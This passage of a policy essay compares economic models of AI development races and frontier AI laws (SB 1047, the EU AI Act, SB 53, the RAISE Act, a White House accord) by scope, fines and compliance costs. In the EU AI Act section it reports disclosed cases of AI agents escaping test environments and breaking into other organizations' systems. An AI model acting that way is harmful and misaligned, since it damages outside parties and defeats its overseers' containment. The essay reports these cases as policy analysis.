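In the first case the risk falls by 18 points. By Gan's formula it would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had ignored the restraint, so most of the reduction comes from the restrained developer adding less danger. Anthropic had argued that its pledge to pause made little sense while rivals went ahead. These figures only partly support that argument, since one developer's restraint lowers the risk, though far less than a common rule does.

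Requiring more safety work from every developer also has a limited effect on its own. If each has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk of racing falls only from 75% to 53.6%. The extra safety research makes each month of delay less valuable, so developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety quota lowers the risk to 4.1%.

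The two shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for customers. Gan's developers lose no income from this because the model leaves out what customers pay during the takeoff period. Real developers need that income, so they would probably offset less of the benefit. Unlike a quota, a licence would also slow developers down if the regulator withheld it until safeguards were ready. Anderljung and colleagues suggested another indirect limit on speed, a standard against large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next.

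If every developer immediately publishes its findings on capabilities, nobody can get ahead, so the race also slows to the pace of the common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. Openness also carries a risk that worried Anderljung and colleagues, who noted that users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on several websites within a week of its limited release to researchers.

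### Whether rivals would slow down too

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single firm can achieve by slowing down. If one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so a firm that slows down has more left for safety. In Gan's model, the share for safety is fixed, and the computing power freed by slowing down goes to customers.

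In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a developer's small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a company's value, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on that boundary. The commitment to slow down also has to be credible, which is a problem for a company that can rewrite its own policy.

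In Gan's model, developers choose one speed for the whole period, so they cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above this threshold. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and both firms can keep to the rate at which the threshold rises. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

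Fudenberg and Koh place the two cutoffs at $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$. Here $g$ is the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of full development speed, $\alpha$ is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and $\beta$ is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. In one of their examples, $g$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, and both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if the other insists on racing.

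The threat that any cheating will restart the race can hold firms back. This threat is weaker when rivals see a new capability only after its deployment, because a firm can then race unnoticed and build a lasting lead. At intermediate risk, firms therefore keep holding back only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal models. Reporting rules could thus support restraint without any fine, but they would not guarantee it, because racing is also a stable outcome. If neither firm can be sure what the other is doing, the result may be a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh found this in an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops cannot start again.

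A greater danger encourages restraint in these two models, but it encourages racing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In that model, the winner takes nearly everything and a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Making developers liable for harm or sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to race. If firms checked on each other's research, the race would slow at first, but its last stage could become less stable. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), competition can also make firms too slow, if they would rather learn from a rival's experiments than go first.

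The choice between these assumptions matters more than the mathematics. Voluntary restraint is most likely to work if developers can see each other's progress, can respond quickly, and believe that slowing down themselves would make them safer. If they believe the catastrophe will come whatever they do, only a rule that changes their payoffs will slow them.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

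A common rule can also fail because it binds the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's AI, for example for hospitals. In the paper's simplest example, the two companies share revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the finished product has 0.5.

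Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. By the formulas of Laufer and colleagues, the developer now does better to contribute nothing, because the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 to comply. The developer's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, and the product becomes a fifth less safe.

If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Each had spent too little on safety because the other took half of the revenue, and neither could trust the other's promise to spend more. Laufer and colleagues include no rival general-purpose developers, so the backfiring in their model comes from the division of work along a supply chain, not from a race. Regulation backfires only when the required level is no higher than what the market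 already provides, and a requirement on the general-purpose developer alone never backfires.

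## Whether SB 1047, the EU AI Act and later rules put the same costs on rivals

A common rule removes the advantage of skipping safeguards only if it covers the rivals that matter, requires actual safeguards as well as documents, can keep a dangerous model off the market, and carries penalties larger than what a developer gains by breaking it. The table compares five instruments on these points: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed; the EU AI Act; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

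| | Who is covered | What it demands | Can it stop a release? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Developers of models that took over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train | Safeguards, a safety protocol, yearly audits | Yes | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| **EU AI Act** | Providers of models with "systemic risk" on the EU market | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
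| **SB 53** | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | A published framework and reports | No | $1 million per violation |
| **RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | A published framework and reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **White House accord** | Its six signatories | Internal controls and audits | No | None |

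The fines look small beside the revenue at stake. In spring 2026 Anthropic was earning $30 billion a year. At that rate, the largest EU fine would equal about 11 days of revenue, and a $1 million fine under SB 53 would equal about 18 minutes. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047's fine for a first violation would have been at most $100 million, just over a day's revenue. None of these fines alone would deter a developer that expected to gain a month's revenue from a breach, so the power to stop a release matters more.

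### SB 1047

Most of SB 1047's duties would have applied before a developer began training a model. The developer would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies others had downloaded. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

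The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using one inside the company for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. This was not a licensing system, because no official had to approve a release in advance, but the attorney general could have asked a court to block one. Fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

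Under one clause of SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have compared its safety protocol with those for comparably powerful models. Cutting safeguards below its rivals' would have weakened a developer's legal defence, giving it a reason to keep up with them on safety. But if the whole industry had cut its safeguards, each developer could have cited the others' weak safeguards in its defence.

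Most of the dispute about SB 1047's costs was about which developers would avoid them. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute about an earlier version argued that computing power gets cheaper so quickly that a rival could train a similar model six months later and fall below the cost threshold. The final bill kept this weakness. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. If the price of computing power halved, a rival could train a model that had cost $150 million for $75 million, and the bill would not cover it.

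OpenAI (2024) wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, and warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers out of California and weaken the US lead over China. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the threat of departures a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. A company therefore could not have escaped the bill by moving its headquarters. It could still have withheld a model from California, but it would have given up a large market.

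Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had a different complaint. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) argued that such a developer cannot control its users any more than the maker of a word processor can stop someone from typing a ransom note. Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Both objections came before the final amendments, but the underlying problem remained. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests and shut the model down, but one that publishes the weights can do neither afterwards. The same duty of care would therefore have cost Meta more than OpenAI. Whether that is unfair depends on whether open release is more dangerous, since a safety rule should make riskier products more expensive.

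Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that companies like itself could manage the burden. It had asked the legislature to weaken the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs, because the science of AI safety was too new for detailed rules, and it got much of what it wanted. Supporters thought the bill already required very little. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and stressed that it required no licence.

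### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

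The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. A company that signs it sets its own criteria in advance for how much systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. The company also agrees to define at least one tier of capability that its models have not yet reached and to estimate when they will reach it. This is an if-then commitment overseen by a regulator, although the company still sets the conditions that trigger action.

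Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to bear the cost of complying with the Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the Act's duties are mandatory even though the Code is voluntary, so a company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies.

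These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic alone had reported four cases by late September.

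The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a developer could spend less on containing its models during tests without breaking the Act, even though outsiders bear the damage. SB 1047 would have left a smaller gap, because its security duties began before training.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

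Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing new frontier models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which New York adopted in December 2025, requires a similar framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that the legislature first passed would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

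Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. In the two-developer example, suppose A promises a safeguard that costs 10 and B promises only to monitor the situation. A can be fined for skipping the safeguard, but B can legally skip it. A can avoid the fine by paying the 10 or by rewriting its framework. Rewriting is cheaper, so a law of this kind rewards vague promises unless customers, employees or courts punish them.

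In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, which relies mostly on transparency, arguing that without it competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. SB 53 removes the advantage of disclosing nothing, but it doesn't require rivals to adopt the same safeguards. About eight weeks after it took effect, Anthropic replaced its own pledge to pause. The law didn't prevent this change, though there is no sign that it caused it.

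Outside auditors could make the promises more reliable. Wiener dropped SB 1047's audit requirement from SB 53 but predicted that it might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require third-party safety audits. However, auditors who only check whether a company follows its own framework can't catch promises that were too weak to begin with.

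### A White House accord without penalties

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding." Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

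The accord covers most of the leading American developers, but a signatory that ignores it loses only reputation. Gan argues that it will not slow the race even if everyone complies, because each developer can still choose its speed. For example, if audits made safety research 25% more productive, the risk in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But racing developers would speed up by raising the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change this response.

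Gan's model does not measure how well the audits would work. Outside auditors could let rivals see each other's progress, which supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit findings.

Less than four weeks earlier, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws had called for the companies to agree to pace development until safety research catches up, with independent verification. Their proposal appears in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development. Its signatories did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may itself raise antitrust concerns.

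Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI that would replace these arrangements. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, wrote in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

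### What compliance costs

The most specific cost estimate comes from Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that does similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and guessed that a large company might spend $25 million on such work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for future rules on outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

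These figures are informed guesses, but the low one is plausible for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that it and many other frontier developers already followed the practices the law would require.

A fixed cost is a greater burden for a smaller company. The same $25 million would be a quarter of the training cost of a model at SB 1047's $100 million minimum. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, similarly warned that the bill would hurt smaller developers already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. SB 53 reduces the problem by applying most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $25 million is less than 5% of that revenue.

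The estimate also leaves out most of the alignment tax, because it covers testing and reporting but not the revenue a developer loses if it finds a danger and holds the model back. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the general public for about two months and later moved more than 100 people to safety work, and none of the American state laws required either step. Those laws are cheap to comply with partly because they leave such expensive decisions to the companies.

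### Rivals in China

OpenAI's warning about China assumes that Chinese developers would not bear similar costs. But since 2023 China has required providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. None of the American laws requires such approval. Zhang and colleagues find, however, that the Chinese rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values," rather than catastrophic risks. A Chinese developer may therefore spend a good deal on compliance without paying for the safeguards that its American rivals need.

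China's measures against catastrophic risks are mostly voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, pledged to assess their models before release. A revised version of the pledge in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields," and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but did not publish the results. A government-backed framework lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks, but it is not binding.

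Alexander responds to the objection by arguing that American rules cost too little to matter. He estimates that the US has ten times as much computing power as China. If safety laws add 2% to the cost of training, an American developer can still train a model about 9.8 times as large as the best Chinese one. He thinks chip exports matter far more, citing a projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold. Some safety rules may help the US, since better protection of model weights makes them harder for Chinese spies to steal.

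This reply is strong for the laws now in force, but it depends on their low cost. If safeguards doubled the cost of training, a tenfold advantage would shrink to fivefold, and a twofold advantage would disappear. Delay is a greater threat to the lead. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, but by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind. The delay Anthropic announced on November 30 was for at least six weeks, a little over a tenth of a one-year lead. Gan's common rule, capped at 12 months of delay, would use up all of that lead. Without the cap, the rule would add 51 months, two to four times the lead Alexander assumed.

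Alexander concedes that competition from China would become a relevant objection if rules grew strong enough to slow American AI substantially, especially once China can make enough of its own chips. He notes that most people who want a complete pause want China to take part. Pause AI, one of the groups with the most far-reaching demands, calls for an enforceable international treaty. Any rule that delays American developers by a year would need a similar agreement, unless their lead was far longer than a year. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require if-then frameworks from their own frontier developers. This would narrow the difference in costs between Chinese and American developers if the thresholds and safeguards were comparable.
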